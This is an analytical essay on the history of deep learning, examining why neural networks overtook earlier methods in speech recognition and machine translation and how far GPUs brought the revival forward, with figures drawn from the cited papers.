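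More transcribed speech is the weakest explanation for the later success of neural networks. The Bing network was trained on only 24 hours of speech, and the Switchboard recordings date from the 1990s. Hinton's complaint that labelled datasets had been thousands of times too small does not fit speech very well. Every frame is a labelled example, so 24 hours at 100 frames a second provides 8.6 million examples, several times the number of training images in the ImageNet contest.

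The evidence for depth is much better. Seide and colleagues built up their network in stages, and the table shows its error on the Switchboard half of the 2000 test.

| System, all trained on 309 hours | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 23.6% |
| One hidden layer, one frame of input | 26.0% |
| One hidden layer, eleven frames | 22.4% |
| Seven hidden layers, eleven frames | 17.1% |
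| The same, with improved labels and small weights removed | 16.1% |

The one-layer and seven-layer networks with eleven frames both had 45.1 million parameters, so size cannot explain the difference between them. Adding layers accounts for 5.3 of the 7.5 points between the first row and the last. A one-layer network of the older type would have beaten the Gaussian system by only 1.2 points, even with modern data and 9,304 outputs.

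The number of output classes mattered too. Early hybrids predicted the states of plain phones, without regard to their neighbours, and Dahl and colleagues found that switching to tied triphone states was crucial. Hinton and colleagues credit most of the overall gain to these states and to the use of neighbouring frames. This seems to conflict with the table, where a shallow network with both gains little, but a network probably needs depth to use them well. Hinton and colleagues also report that two hidden layers were enough to beat the best Gaussian training methods if the outputs were tied states.

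Deep networks and large output layers both require a lot of arithmetic. In the Switchboard network, connecting 2,048 units to 9,304 outputs takes 19 million weights, 42% of the total. A network with two layers of the same width would still need more than half the arithmetic of the full one. GPUs made training between ten and a hundred times faster, so a ten-day run on GPUs would have taken between 100 days and almost three years without them.

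Ordinary computers had also been getting faster, but Gaussian systems could benefit more because engineers could spread their training over many machines, which was hard to do with a neural network. In 2004, one training pass of an IBM model on 2,000 hours of speech took slightly over 80 processor-days, a manageable job for a cluster. Training a neural network required a single device that was fast enough, and none was available yet.

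### The claims of human parity

By 2016 deep networks had passed the old records, and Microsoft announced that its system transcribed telephone calls as well as people did. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) compared the system with professional transcribers on the 2000 test. The transcribers had an error rate of 5.9% on the Switchboard calls and 11.3% on CallHome, against 5.8% and 11.0% for the system. Researchers had long quoted a human error rate of 4%, but the paper traces that figure to a "personal communication" with no clear origin.

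The margin of 0.1 points was about 21 words, since the Switchboard part of the test has about 21,400. IBM disputed the human figure in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). It had three people transcribe the calls independently and a fourth, senior transcriber check their work. The first pass alone took 12 to 13 times the length of the recording. This gave a human error rate of 5.1%, as Speech Technology's *IBM Speech Recognition Nears Human Rate* reported, while IBM's own system was at 5.5%. IBM concluded that parity was attainable on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome. The two human estimates differ by more than the two companies' systems do, so it is hard to say whether or when parity arrived.

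IBM reached an error rate of 5.1% later in 2017, though the last 0.1 points came from adjusting the language models to each test set. The same system had error rates of 7.7% to 8.2% on the tests of 2002 to 2004, and on CallHome it was about 3 points behind people. Both companies also combined several networks, and IBM's best single acoustic network had an error rate of 7.2% with a simple language model. At best, these results show that large combined systems matched people on calls from 40 speakers, and those calls were unusually easy for IBM's system.

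Progress on Switchboard then slowed. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) gives 4.3% as the best published result, along with reasons to doubt it. Aksënova and Flynn (2021), in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?*, note that systems with impressive benchmark scores could still struggle in a different use. A 2022 score is too old to describe the systems of 2025 and 2026. Switchboard would also be a poor test of them, because there is little room to improve on 4.3% and some of the remaining error reflects disagreements between human transcribers.

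### The pace in each period

The rates below compare systems tested on the same calls. They exclude the 2011 step from Gaussian mixtures to a deep network because that result compares two methods rather than systems from two dates.

| Years | Test calls | Systems compared | Word error rate | Relative reduction per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2000 | 2000 test, both parts | Dragon 1998, Cambridge 2000 | 30.0% to 25.4% | 8% |
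| 2003–2004 | EARS progress test | BBN/LIMSI, combined | 17.5% to 13.5% | 23% |
| 2003–2004 | 2003 test | Best of 2003, IBM 2004 | 20.4% to 16.1% | 21% |
| 2004–2017 | 2003 test | IBM, combined | 16.1% to 8.1% | 5% |
| 2015–2017 | 2000 test, Switchboard part | IBM, single recurrent network | 9.9% to 7.2% | 15% |
| 2015–2017 | 2000 test, Switchboard part | IBM, combined | 8.0% to 5.1% | 20% |
| 2017–2022 | 2000 test, Switchboard part | Best published | 5.1% to 4.3% | 3% |

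The fourth row is the most surprising, because it shows that IBM took thirteen years to halve its error rate on the 2003 calls, even though those years include the whole change to deep learning. At the pace of 2003 to 2004, it would have taken three. The pace varied a good deal over the thirteen years. Progress was probably slow just after 2004, and the later rows show that it was rapid from 2015 to 2017. Deep learning ended a slow period in speech recognition, but even its fast years were no faster than the last years of Gaussian systems under EARS.

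A burst of progress is not by itself evidence of new ideas. The EARS burst came largely from money, which bought ten times as much transcribed speech. But researchers and money are a poor explanation for the breakthrough of 2010 and 2011, because a few small teams produced it and the large corporate efforts followed. Hiring and competition between IBM and Microsoft may well explain part of the pace of later progress.

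New ideas contributed less than the size of the jump suggests. Seide and colleagues describe their method as a combination of classic neural hybrids, traditional tied states and layer-by-layer pre-training. Only the pre-training was recent, and it improved the Switchboard result by less than one point. The rest was a new combination of old parts, which researchers could hardly have tested at full scale before they had GPUs. The timing therefore suggests that computing power was the main cause and that the use of tied states as outputs was the most important new idea. IBM's Michael Picheny likewise credited the pace of progress in 2017 to deep learning and GPUs together. But nobody tried training a deep network with thousands of outputs on the computers of 2004, which would have settled the question, so some of the delay may have been due to neglect.

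## Machine translation before and after neural networks

Machine translation changed later than image and speech recognition. AlexNet won its contest in 2012, but no purely neural system beat the best conventional translation system on a large public test until 2015, and companies such as Google and Systran adopted neural translation only in 2016. This delay helps to distinguish between explanations of the transition. By the end of 2012, anyone could buy GPUs and deep learning had already succeeded in the other two fields, so translation must have lacked something that image and speech recognition either had or did not need.

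### Phrase-based translation

For about a decade before the switch to neural networks, the standard method was phrase-based translation. It learned from parallel text, which consists of documents and their human translations, matched sentence by sentence. A program estimated which words in each pair of sentences corresponded, then extracted phrases and their translations. A phrase was any short run of words, whether or not it was a grammatical unit. The program stored these pairs in a phrase table, where "blue house" might appear next to "maison bleue" with a probability based on how often the two occurred together.

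To translate a new sentence, the system cuts it into phrases, looks up possible translations of each and tries them in different orders. It gives every candidate translation e of the source sentence f a score and searches for the highest:

score(e, f) = w₁·h₁(e, f) + w₂·h₂(e, f) + … + wₙ·hₙ(e, f)

One of the h terms is the log probability of the chosen phrases in the phrase table. Another comes from a language model like the ones in speech recognition, which estimates how natural the output is. The language model needs only text in the target language, which is much easier to find than parallel text. Other terms penalise moving phrases a long way or producing too few words. Engineers set the weights w by tuning the system on a small set of sentences with known translations.

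In phrase-based translation, each choice of wording depends mainly on nearby words, so the method has trouble when distant words depend on one another, as the parts of a German verb often do. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) contrasts the many separately tuned components of a phrase-based system with a single network that learns the whole task.

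### The pace from 2007 to 2012

The usual measure of translation quality is BLEU, which compares a system's output with a human reference translation:

BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to p₄, for four-word sequences. B is a penalty for output shorter than the reference. Even an excellent human translator would score well below 100, because two good translations of a sentence rarely use the same words.

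WMT, the field's annual contest, uses new test texts each year, so winning scores from different years can't be compared directly. In *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) therefore paid online workers to rate the best entries from 2007 and 2012 for seven European language pairs. The workers rated each translation from 0 to 100, once for fluency and once for adequacy (how well it expressed the meaning of the reference translation). The researchers mixed in deliberately damaged translations and discarded the ratings of workers who could not reliably tell them from the undamaged ones.

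The average ratings rose by only 4.5 points for fluency and 2.0 for adequacy, but the 2012 texts were harder. One current system, run on both tests, scored 5.9 points lower for fluency and 8.3 lower for adequacy on the 2012 texts. Adding these differences gives five-year gains of 10.4 and 10.3 points, or about 2 points a year. Czech to English gained more than 20 points on both measures, while English to German gained nothing in fluency and 2.9 points in adequacy.

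Four-fifths of the adequacy gain comes from the correction, which may be too large. On Czech to English, the current system's BLEU fell from 52.3 on the 2007 texts to 25.0 on the 2012 texts. That drop is surprisingly large, and the system may have learned from the 2007 texts and their translations, which had been public for years. Without the correction, progress was between 0.4 and 0.9 points a year. The true pace was probably between the corrected and uncorrected estimates, so phrase-based translation was improving, but slowly.

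### The encoder-decoder

The networks that succeeded in image and speech recognition had inputs and outputs of fixed size. But a sentence can have any length, and its translation may have a different length and word order. Speech recognition systems used hidden Markov models to handle varying lengths, but this depended on sounds and words coming in the same order.

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, solved this with two recurrent networks. The encoder reads the source sentence one word at a time. Each word enters as a list of 1,000 numbers, which the network also learns. After each word x_t, the encoder computes a new hidden state from the word and the previous state:

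h_t = f(x_t, h_(t−1))

The state after the last word, v, is a list of 8,000 numbers that represents the whole sentence. The decoder starts from v and gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The program picks a word, feeds it back in as the next input and repeats until the decoder produces an end-of-sentence marker. The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its words:

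P(y₁, …, y_m | x) = P(y₁ | v) · P(y₂ | v, y₁) · … · P(y_m | v, y₁, …, y_(m−1))

Training adjusted both networks together to make the human translations more probable. Both were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a 1997 design that can retain information over many steps.

On the English–French test from WMT 2014, one such network scored 30.6 BLEU and five combined scored 34.8. A standard phrase-based system scored 33.3, and the best contest entry scored 37.0. Hinton's claim that this system already beat the state of the art is therefore overstated. The score rose to 36.5 when the network helped choose among 1,000 candidate translations from the phrase-based system.

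One of the largest gains came from reversing the order of the words in the source sentence, a trivial change that raised the BLEU score from 25.9 to 30.6. Sutskever and colleagues could not fully explain the gain, but suspected that training became easier because the first words of the source were now close to the first words of the translation.

### Attention

An encoder-decoder has to fit a sentence of any length into the same number of values, and its translations get worse as sentences get longer. Bahdanau and colleagues removed this bottleneck with attention. Their encoder keeps a separate list of numbers h_j for each source word, computed by reading the sentence in both directions, so that h_j describes the word in its context. Before writing the i-th word of the translation, the decoder does three calculations:

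e_ij = a(s_(i−1), h_j)

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

c_i = Σ_j α_ij · h_j

A small network, a, scores how relevant source word j is, given the decoder's current state s_(i−1). The model then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one and uses them to average the source words. The decoder uses this average, c_i, to write its next word. Backpropagation trains the scoring network along with everything else. When translating "the man" into "l'homme", for example, the model gives weight to both English words, since the form of the French article depends on the noun.

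With the same training data and hidden layers of the same size, attention raised BLEU from 17.8 to 26.8, and the score no longer fell on sentences of 50 words or more. Longer training raised the score to 28.5, still well below the 33.3 of Moses, the standard phrase-based software. But the network had a vocabulary of only 30,000 words in each language and replaced all others with an "unknown" marker. On sentences without unknown words, it scored 36.2, against 35.6 for Moses. Such sentences are probably easier than average, but the comparison suggests that rare words were now the main problem.

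### Subword units and back-translation

A larger vocabulary requires more computation because the decoder must calculate a probability for every word at every step. German is especially difficult because it forms long compound nouns. *Assessing the Tolerance of Neural Machine Translation Systems Against Speech Recognition Errors* (2019) cites a finding that 30,000 words cover only 69% of the German nouns in the WMT 2014 data.

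An early remedy was to match each unknown-word marker to its source word, then copy that word or look up its translation. In 2015, this added 1.9 BLEU to a combination of six-layer networks, raising its English–French score to 37.5, just above that of the best phrase-based system. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, call this perhaps the first success of its kind.

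Subword units are a more general solution. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015), by Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, adapts byte pair encoding, a data compression method from 1994. The program splits every word in the training text into characters. It then finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, merges it into a new symbol, and repeats this a set number of times. Common words end up as single symbols, and rare ones remain in pieces that the network can still translate.

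Google used a similar method. In its tests, subwords raised the score of a single network from 37.9 to 39.0 on English–French and from 23.1 to 24.6 on English–German. These gains probably understate the value of subwords, because Google's word-based network already copied unknown words.

Neural systems also lacked a good way to use text in a single language, which phrase-based systems had always used through the language model. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) introduced back-translation to do this in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*. To improve an English–German system, they used a German–English system to translate ordinary German text into English, then added the resulting pairs to the training data, with the machine's English as the source and the original German as the target. The English contains mistakes, but the network still learns to produce German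 from text that people wrote. The method added 2.8 to 3.7 BLEU on English–German in both directions, and 2.1 to 3.4 on Turkish–English, which had much less parallel text.

### Scores and human ratings on WMT 2014

The table gives BLEU scores on the WMT 2014 test set, most of them from the comparison by Wu and colleagues. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. The series ends just before the Transformer, the 2017 design that replaced recurrent networks.

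| Year | System | English–French, single | English–French, ensemble | English–German, single | English–German, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Best phrase-based | 37.0 | | 20.7 | |
| 2014 | Encoder-decoder | 30.6 | 34.8 | | |
| 2014–15 | Attention | 28.5 | | 16.9 | |
| 2015 | Six layers, copies rare words | 33.1 | 37.5 | | |
| 2016 | Deep-Att, a deeper attention network | 39.2 | 40.4 | 20.6 | |
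| 2016 | Google | 39.0 | 40.4 | 24.6 | 26.2 |
| 2016 | Google, tuned for BLEU | 39.9 | 41.2 | 24.6 | 26.3 |

Among these systems, neural networks overtook phrase-based translation a year later on English–German than on English–French. English–German had only 5 million sentence pairs for training, compared with 36 million for English–French, and German words are harder to cover with a fixed vocabulary.

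Google also asked bilingual raters to score English–French translations from 0 to 6. The best phrase-based system averaged 3.87, Google's untuned neural ensemble 4.46 and the human translators 4.82. On a 100-point scale, the ensemble's lead over the phrase-based system is 9.8 points, which allows a rough comparison with the earlier period. The last column below compares the best phrase-based systems of 2014 with Google's untuned ensembles of 2016.

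| Average gain per year | 2007–2012, uncorrected | 2007–2012, corrected for harder texts | 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French, BLEU | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| English–German, BLEU | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| English–French, human rating out of 100 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 1.5 to 1.8 | 4.9 |

Human ratings suggest that progress on English–French became about three times as fast, or more. BLEU scores clearly show a speed-up on English–German but not on English–French. The raters, questions and test texts all differed between the two periods, so these ratios are very approximate.

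Google's claim that its new system reduced errors by about 60% compared with its previous service also comes from such ratings. The figure is the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the new system closed, not a drop in the number of errors. It ranged from 58% to 87% across six language pairs. Each test used 500 isolated and fairly simple sentences. The raters also made mistakes, giving full marks to one French sentence whose meaning was wrong.

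*Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality* (Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues, 2016) compared a neural system with three leading statistical ones by how much editing their English–German translations of TED talks needed. According to the summary in *Assessing the Tolerance*, the neural system improved the edit rate by 26% and made 70% fewer errors in verb order than the next best system. Verb order often depends on distant words, so a network that reads the whole sentence should help most there. But the neural system's quality fell quickly as sentences approached 35 words.

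### Objections to BLEU

A BLEU score depends on the software that computes it. Sutskever and colleagues found that the best WMT entry scored 37.0 with their script and 35.8 on the contest's website, a difference almost as large as their ensemble's lead over the standard phrase-based system. Researchers can also raise BLEU without improving translations. Google's extra tuning added 0.8 points on English–French, but the human rating of its translations went from 4.46 to 4.44. Without that tuning, Google's ensemble tied with Deep-Att, so its record on this language pair depended on a BLEU gain that did not come with better human ratings.

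Systems with equal BLEU scores can also make different errors. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared a neural and a phrase-based system that both scored 34.5 on German–English. It estimated that the neural system left out 5.9% of the source words and the phrase-based system 3.5%. Readers may not notice omissions in fluent text. BLEU is also unreliable for ranking systems or languages. *Online Versus Offline NMT Quality* (2020) notes that human judges contradicted automatic metrics at WMT 2019, and *DivEMT* (2022) found that such metrics were poor predictors of how much editing was needed for translations into different languages.

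The pace of progress in translation is also hard to measure because nobody knows what score a perfect system would get. Relative error reduction, which suits images and speech, therefore has no equivalent here. A rough substitute is to estimate how much more training data an older system would need to match a newer one. Koehn and Knowles report that each doubling of the data adds a fixed amount to a phrase-based system's BLEU score. In their English–Spanish experiment, the gain was about 1.2 points per doubling on average and 0.9 over the last four doublings. With all the data, the neural system led by 2.7 points, so the phrase-based system would have needed roughly five to eight times as much parallel text to match it.

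### Ideas, compute or data

A shortage of parallel text does not explain the wait for neural translation between the major European languages. Koehn and Knowles trained neural and statistical systems on different fractions of 386 million words of English–Spanish text.

| English words in the parallel text | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
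| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

The neural system overtook the phrase-based one somewhere between 15 and 24 million words of training text. Translation researchers had used the proceedings of the European Parliament since the mid-2000s, and these supply 61 million words for English–French alone. However, the crossover applies to a 2017 network with attention and subwords, and earlier networks presumably needed more text. A language model trained on two billion words of additional text raised the phrase-based score to 30.4 and cut the neural lead to 0.7 points. Before back-translation, neural systems had no equally good way to use such text, so they were held back partly by the lack of a technique for using existing data.

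Compute explains more, but probably not the delay between 2012 and 2014. Sutskever and colleagues trained each network for about ten days on eight GPUs, four times as many as AlexNet used. At the speed they report for a single GPU, the same training would have taken about a month, which is slow but feasible, even on somewhat older chips. If ordinary processors were ten to a hundred times slower, as they were in speech recognition, it would have taken between one and ten years. Neural translation therefore needed GPUs, but they had been available for several years.

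In 2012, neural machine translation mainly lacked a workable design for inputs and outputs of varying length. Such designs were not entirely new, since researchers had tried end-to-end neural translation in the 1990s with little success, and the LSTM dated from 1997. Once the encoder-decoder worked at full scale, other improvements followed quickly. Small teams published the papers on attention, subwords and back-translation between September 2014 and November 2015. This cluster is consistent with a new supply of easy ideas.

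Effort and compute rose sharply in the final stage. The 2014 encoder-decoder paper has three authors and Google's has 31. Google trained its basic English–French network on 96 GPUs for six days, seven times as many GPU-days as Sutskever and colleagues used, and on newer chips. Some of the gain from 2014 to 2016 therefore came from the added resources, though it is impossible to tell how much from the scores alone. Google also borrowed an idea from image recognition, adding each layer's input to its output. Without this, networks of eight layers trained very poorly. Wu and colleagues wrote that slow training had held back innovation because it limited how quickly researchers could run experiments. Running the finished systems was becoming less of an obstacle. In *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?*, Junczys-Dowmunt, Dwojak and Hoang (2016) concluded that their software was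 already fast enough for commercial use.

For languages with little parallel text, data remained the main constraint. At the smallest training size, Koehn and Knowles's neural system produced fluent Spanish unrelated to the source. Neural systems also performed poorly on subjects missing from their training data. One trained on medical documents scored 3.9 on legal texts, against 10.2 for a phrase-based system trained on the same data. The date of the transition in translation therefore depends on the language and subject, and the WMT scores cover the cases most favourable to neural networks.

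## Graphics processors and the timing of the revival

Neural translation still needed a new design after GPUs went on sale. In speech and image recognition, most of the design was decades old, so the timing of change in those fields could have depended on better hardware. How many years GPUs saved depends on how much faster they trained a network than ordinary processors (CPUs) did. Published speedups range from about 3 times to more than 70 times.

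### Training as matrix multiplication

A layer with a table of weights W turns an input x into f(W·x), where f is the nonlinearity. Training programs usually process a batch of examples together. If the inputs are the columns of a matrix X, one matrix product does almost all the work of the layer:

Y = f(W · X)

Backpropagation needs two more products. Let D hold, for each example, the gradient of the error with respect to W·X, and let ᵀ mark a matrix with its rows and columns swapped. Then

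gradient for the weights = D · Xᵀ

gradient for the layer before = Wᵀ · D

All three products take the same number of multiplications. Each entry of a product is a separate sum, so thousands of arithmetic units can work on different entries at once. Multiplying two n by n matrices takes n³ multiplications but involves only 2n² input numbers, so a chip can use each number many times after fetching it from memory.

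A CPU spends much of its chip area on finishing a single task quickly, for example by guessing which instruction will come next. A GPU uses that area for more arithmetic units. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010), a study from Intel, compared Intel's four-core Core i7-960 with Nvidia's GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 simple arithmetic units. The card could read 141 gigabytes a second from its memory, while the CPU could read 32.

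### From pixel shaders to CUDA

Early users of GPUs had to express their calculations as graphics operations. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), Steinkraus, Buck and Simard trained a two-layer network with pixel shaders, small programs that calculate the colour of each pixel in a triangle. Shaders could not share results between pixels, so adding up a row of products, the basic step of matrix multiplication, took several passes.

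An Nvidia graphics card trained a neural network with 1,000 hidden units 3.3 times as fast as a basic CPU program did. But Intel's software library made the CPU program 2.2 times as fast, so the card was only about 1.5 times as fast as the improved program. An ATI card was faster than the Nvidia card, but its arithmetic was less precise and the network it trained made about twice as many errors.

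Convolutional networks needed an extra step because they apply small detectors across an image. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, rearranged the data so that each convolutional layer also became a matrix product. This made training 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast on a CPU and 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast on a GPU. Most of the gain therefore came from the rearrangement, and the extra speed from a GPU hardly justified the effort of using one in 2006.

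Nvidia's CUDA, a programming system from 2007, removed much of that trouble. *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors* (Catanzaro, Sundaram and Keutzer, 2008) explains that a programmer writes in C++ and marks the heavy calculations for the GPU. Up to 512 threads (parallel strands of a program) can share a small, fast memory to add up results together. The card used in the paper cost $300.

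In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng used CUDA to pre-train networks on a graphics card, layer by layer and without labels. Moving data to and from the card was the main bottleneck, so they kept all the weights on the card and sent it examples in large groups. The table gives the time to process a million examples on a GTX 280 and on a dual-core CPU running the fastest software library they found.

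| Weights in the layer | CPU | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 497 s | 38.6 s | 12.9 |
| 4.2 million | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2 |
| 36.9 million | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0 |
| 45.1 million | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6 |

On the largest layer, the GPU took 29 minutes and the CPU almost 35 hours. In a different design, where each hidden unit received input from only one patch of the image, the GPU was only about 10 times faster because the program had to multiply many small matrices. A four-layer network with about 100 million weights took around a day to train on the GPU instead of several weeks. The earlier networks of this kind that Raina and colleagues listed had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights.

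### Contest winners and AlexNet's two cards

Dean writes in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* that networks trained on GPUs beat other methods in a wide variety of vision contests. AlexNet was not the first of these networks. Scherer, Schulz and Behnke report in *Accelerating large-scale convolutional neural networks with parallel graphics multiprocessors* that CUDA made training a convolutional network about a hundred times as fast. Some of the researchers behind the 2011 paper *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, by Ciresan, Meier and colleagues, had trained plain networks on GPUs in 2010. The 2011 paper gave the best published results on a benchmark of handwritten digits and two of object recognition, NORB and CIFAR-10. The error rates were 0.35% on the digits, 2.53% on NORB and 19.51% on CIFAR-10. Deep networks trained by simple backpropagation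 did better than shallower ones.

These networks had the main ingredients of AlexNet a year earlier, but they worked on small images. ImageNet was a harder test that the whole vision field followed.

AlexNet ran on two GTX 580 gaming cards in one computer. Each card handled part of the network, and the two exchanged results over the computer's internal connections. A university group could easily afford such a machine.

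### Google's 16,000 cores and the rerun

In 2012 Google connected 1,000 machines, with a total of 16,000 CPU cores, to train one network with more than a billion weights. After the network was trained on unlabelled YouTube frames, some of its neurons responded strongly to human faces and others to cats. A blog post from the week of the paper's presentation, *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, credits the advance to "throwing more computation at the problem".

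A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues repeated the experiment on three machines with four GPUs each (*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, 2013). Their network had 1.8 billion weights and trained in a couple of days on 10 million YouTube thumbnails. Its best face neuron separated faces from other images with 88.2% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for guessing, and its best cat neuron reached 73.0%.

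Twelve GPUs therefore did the work of 16,000 cores, even though each GPU was not 1,300 times as fast as a core. If Google's cores could multiply matrices as quickly as those of the Core i7 that Lee and colleagues tested, the cluster would have had roughly 30 times the arithmetic capacity of the twelve GPUs. Most of this capacity was presumably wasted because the machines had to keep exchanging results. Copying a gigabyte of weights over an ordinary network takes at least 8 seconds, while a GPU computes the gradients for one image in milliseconds. Coates and colleagues concentrated the arithmetic in a few machines and linked them with much faster connections.

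Coates and colleagues then used 16 machines to train a network with 11.2 billion weights, but its best neurons were worse at recognising all three test objects, with accuracy falling to 86.5% for faces and 69.4% for cats. They report that added nonlinearities and substantial tuning improved these figures only slightly, and that networks of this size may need new algorithms or methods of analysis. Hardware had advanced faster than the methods for using it. AlexNet, which had only 60 million weights and was trained on labelled images, changed the field far more than either of these much larger networks.

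### Hooker's hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) argues that hardware helped determine which approach succeeded, as well as speeding it up. An idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Success requires many things to go right at once, and one unsuitable component can make a good idea look bad.

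Neural networks are Hooker's main example. By 1989 researchers had combined backpropagation with convolutional networks, but CPUs were poor at large matrix products because all the data had to pass through a narrow channel between processor and memory. Engineers built special machines in the 1980s and 1990s, many of them for the logic programming that dominated AI at the time. Machines for neural networks had too few buyers to pay for new versions. Gamers paid for the development of GPUs, and Hooker calls it a fluke that these chips also suited neural networks. Steinkraus and colleagues support this account. One of them had seen several projects with special hardware fail, and in their paper they complain of high prices, poor software and machines that were obsolete within a few years.

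Hooker overstates the case when she writes that training networks with multiple layers on CPUs "simply wasn't possible". Google's network had nine layers and ran on CPUs, and LeCun's 1998 network had seven. Training a large network on one affordable computer was impractical, which is a weaker claim. She also writes that the rerun used four GPUs, but it used three machines with four GPUs each.

### Support vector machines on GPUs

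Hooker's argument would be strongest if GPUs had been useless for methods that competed with neural networks. This seemed true in 2005, when Steinkraus and colleagues considered support vector machines, hidden Markov models, decision trees and several other methods for their GPU and rejected them all because they needed too much memory access.

Three years later, Catanzaro and colleagues trained support vector machines on a GPU without much difficulty. The training program gives each example a weight, which determines how much the example affects the boundary between categories. It repeatedly adjusts two of these weights and then updates a running error value for every example. These updates are independent, so the GPU can run each one in its own thread.

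Training on a graphics processor was 9 to 35 times as fast as with LIBSVM, a CPU program. Training on 561,012 examples took 34 minutes instead of more than 18 hours. Classifying new examples was 81 to 138 times as fast as with LIBSVM, but only 5 to 24 times as fast as with a CPU program that the researchers had optimised themselves. These results came a year before Raina's for neural networks.

GPUs were available to the older methods well before 2012, but the faster support vector machines were no more accurate. On all five datasets in the accuracy test, the GPU version labelled exactly as many examples correctly as LIBSVM. Extra speed would have allowed training on more examples, but the hand-designed features describing each image would have stayed the same. In a neural network, researchers could use the extra computing power to add layers and weights, which also improved the features.

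This is a reason to doubt that luck alone decided between the two methods. If improving with more compute counts as a merit, neural networks won on merit, and the hardware determined when this became apparent. Hooker's argument is harder to dismiss for ideas that nobody developed because the chips did not suit them. She cites capsule networks, a later design meant to handle rotated objects better, which runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs. We do not know how well such ideas would have worked on other hardware, and Hooker concedes that this is hard to model.

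### How many years the speed-up was worth

A simple illustration converts a speed-up into time. Suppose that without GPUs, the compute available to researchers would have doubled every 21 months, or 1.75 years. A chip that is s times as fast then brings results forward by

years gained = 1.75 · log₂(s)

| Comparison | Speed-up | Years gained |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, average of 14 tasks | 2.5 | 2.3 |
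| Lee and colleagues, matrix multiplication | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Raina and colleagues, image patches | 10 | 5.8 |
| Raina and colleagues, largest layer | 72.6 | 10.8 |

Both papers used a GTX 280, so the card does not explain the gap between about 2 years and 11. The average of 2.5 is too low for neural networks because it includes tasks such as sorting, at which the GPU was slower than the CPU. In matrix multiplication, the relevant task, the card performed 364 billion operations a second and the Core i7 94 billion. Lee and colleagues left out the time to move data to the card, which favours the GPU, but they worked for a company that sold CPUs. The blogger mrb objected in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth* that they had compared a two-year-old GPU with a recent CPU. The objection has some merit. In tests by Coates and colleagues, an overclocked GTX 580, the type of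 card used to train AlexNet, multiplied matrices at 1,221 billion operations a second. This is 13 times the figure for the Core i7 and would correspond to 6.5 years.

The 72.6-fold speed-up probably overstates the difference between the chips. Raina and colleagues explain that GPUs handle large matrices more efficiently, but in their own timings the GPU's time per weight fell by only 13% between the 4.2-million-weight layer and the largest one, while the CPU's almost quadrupled. If the CPU's time per weight had stayed constant, the speed-up on the largest layer would have been about 19-fold, equivalent to 7.4 years. Their CPU also had two cores rather than four. But they used the best library they could find, so a researcher choosing a machine in 2009 may well have faced a 70-fold gap.

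### The date of the change and the pace afterwards

GPUs probably brought the revival forward by three to seven years. Their effect came soon after they became easy to program, with the first speech results within about two years of CUDA and AlexNet within five. But even seven years is a small part of the 26 between the popular backpropagation paper of 1986 and AlexNet. General growth in computing provided most of the increase in power that the revival needed. Dean thought a million-fold increase was necessary after 1990, and he credits it to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If Hooker is right that CPU performance rose about a thousandfold from 1980 to 2010, CPUs alone could hardly have provided that increase, and GPUs and the use of many processors together had to make up the rest.

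Google's experiment also suggests that the revival did not depend entirely on GPUs. In 2012 a rich company could already train very large networks on CPUs, so it might have produced something like AlexNet within a few years without GPUs. A university group without GPUs would have had to wait much longer. GPUs therefore affected who could do the research, because many more people could test ideas on a $300 card than on 1,000 machines.

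The pace after 2012 is harder to attribute to GPUs. Replacing a CPU with a GPU is a one-time gain, which shifts the curve of progress earlier without making it steeper. But GPUs can speed up research for a while by allowing more experiments, which raises E in the idea production function. If experimental compute were the only input and λ were 0.5, ten times as much compute would make growth 3.2 times as fast at first. The effect would then fade as ideas became harder to find, unless compute kept growing.

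Part of that growth came from better chips. Once neural networks had proved effective, manufacturers designed hardware for them, so the match between the two was no longer accidental. Dean reports that Google's first such chip, which ran already trained networks, was 10 to 100 times better in speed and energy efficiency than the CPUs and GPUs of the time. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can direct hardware design as well as follow it.

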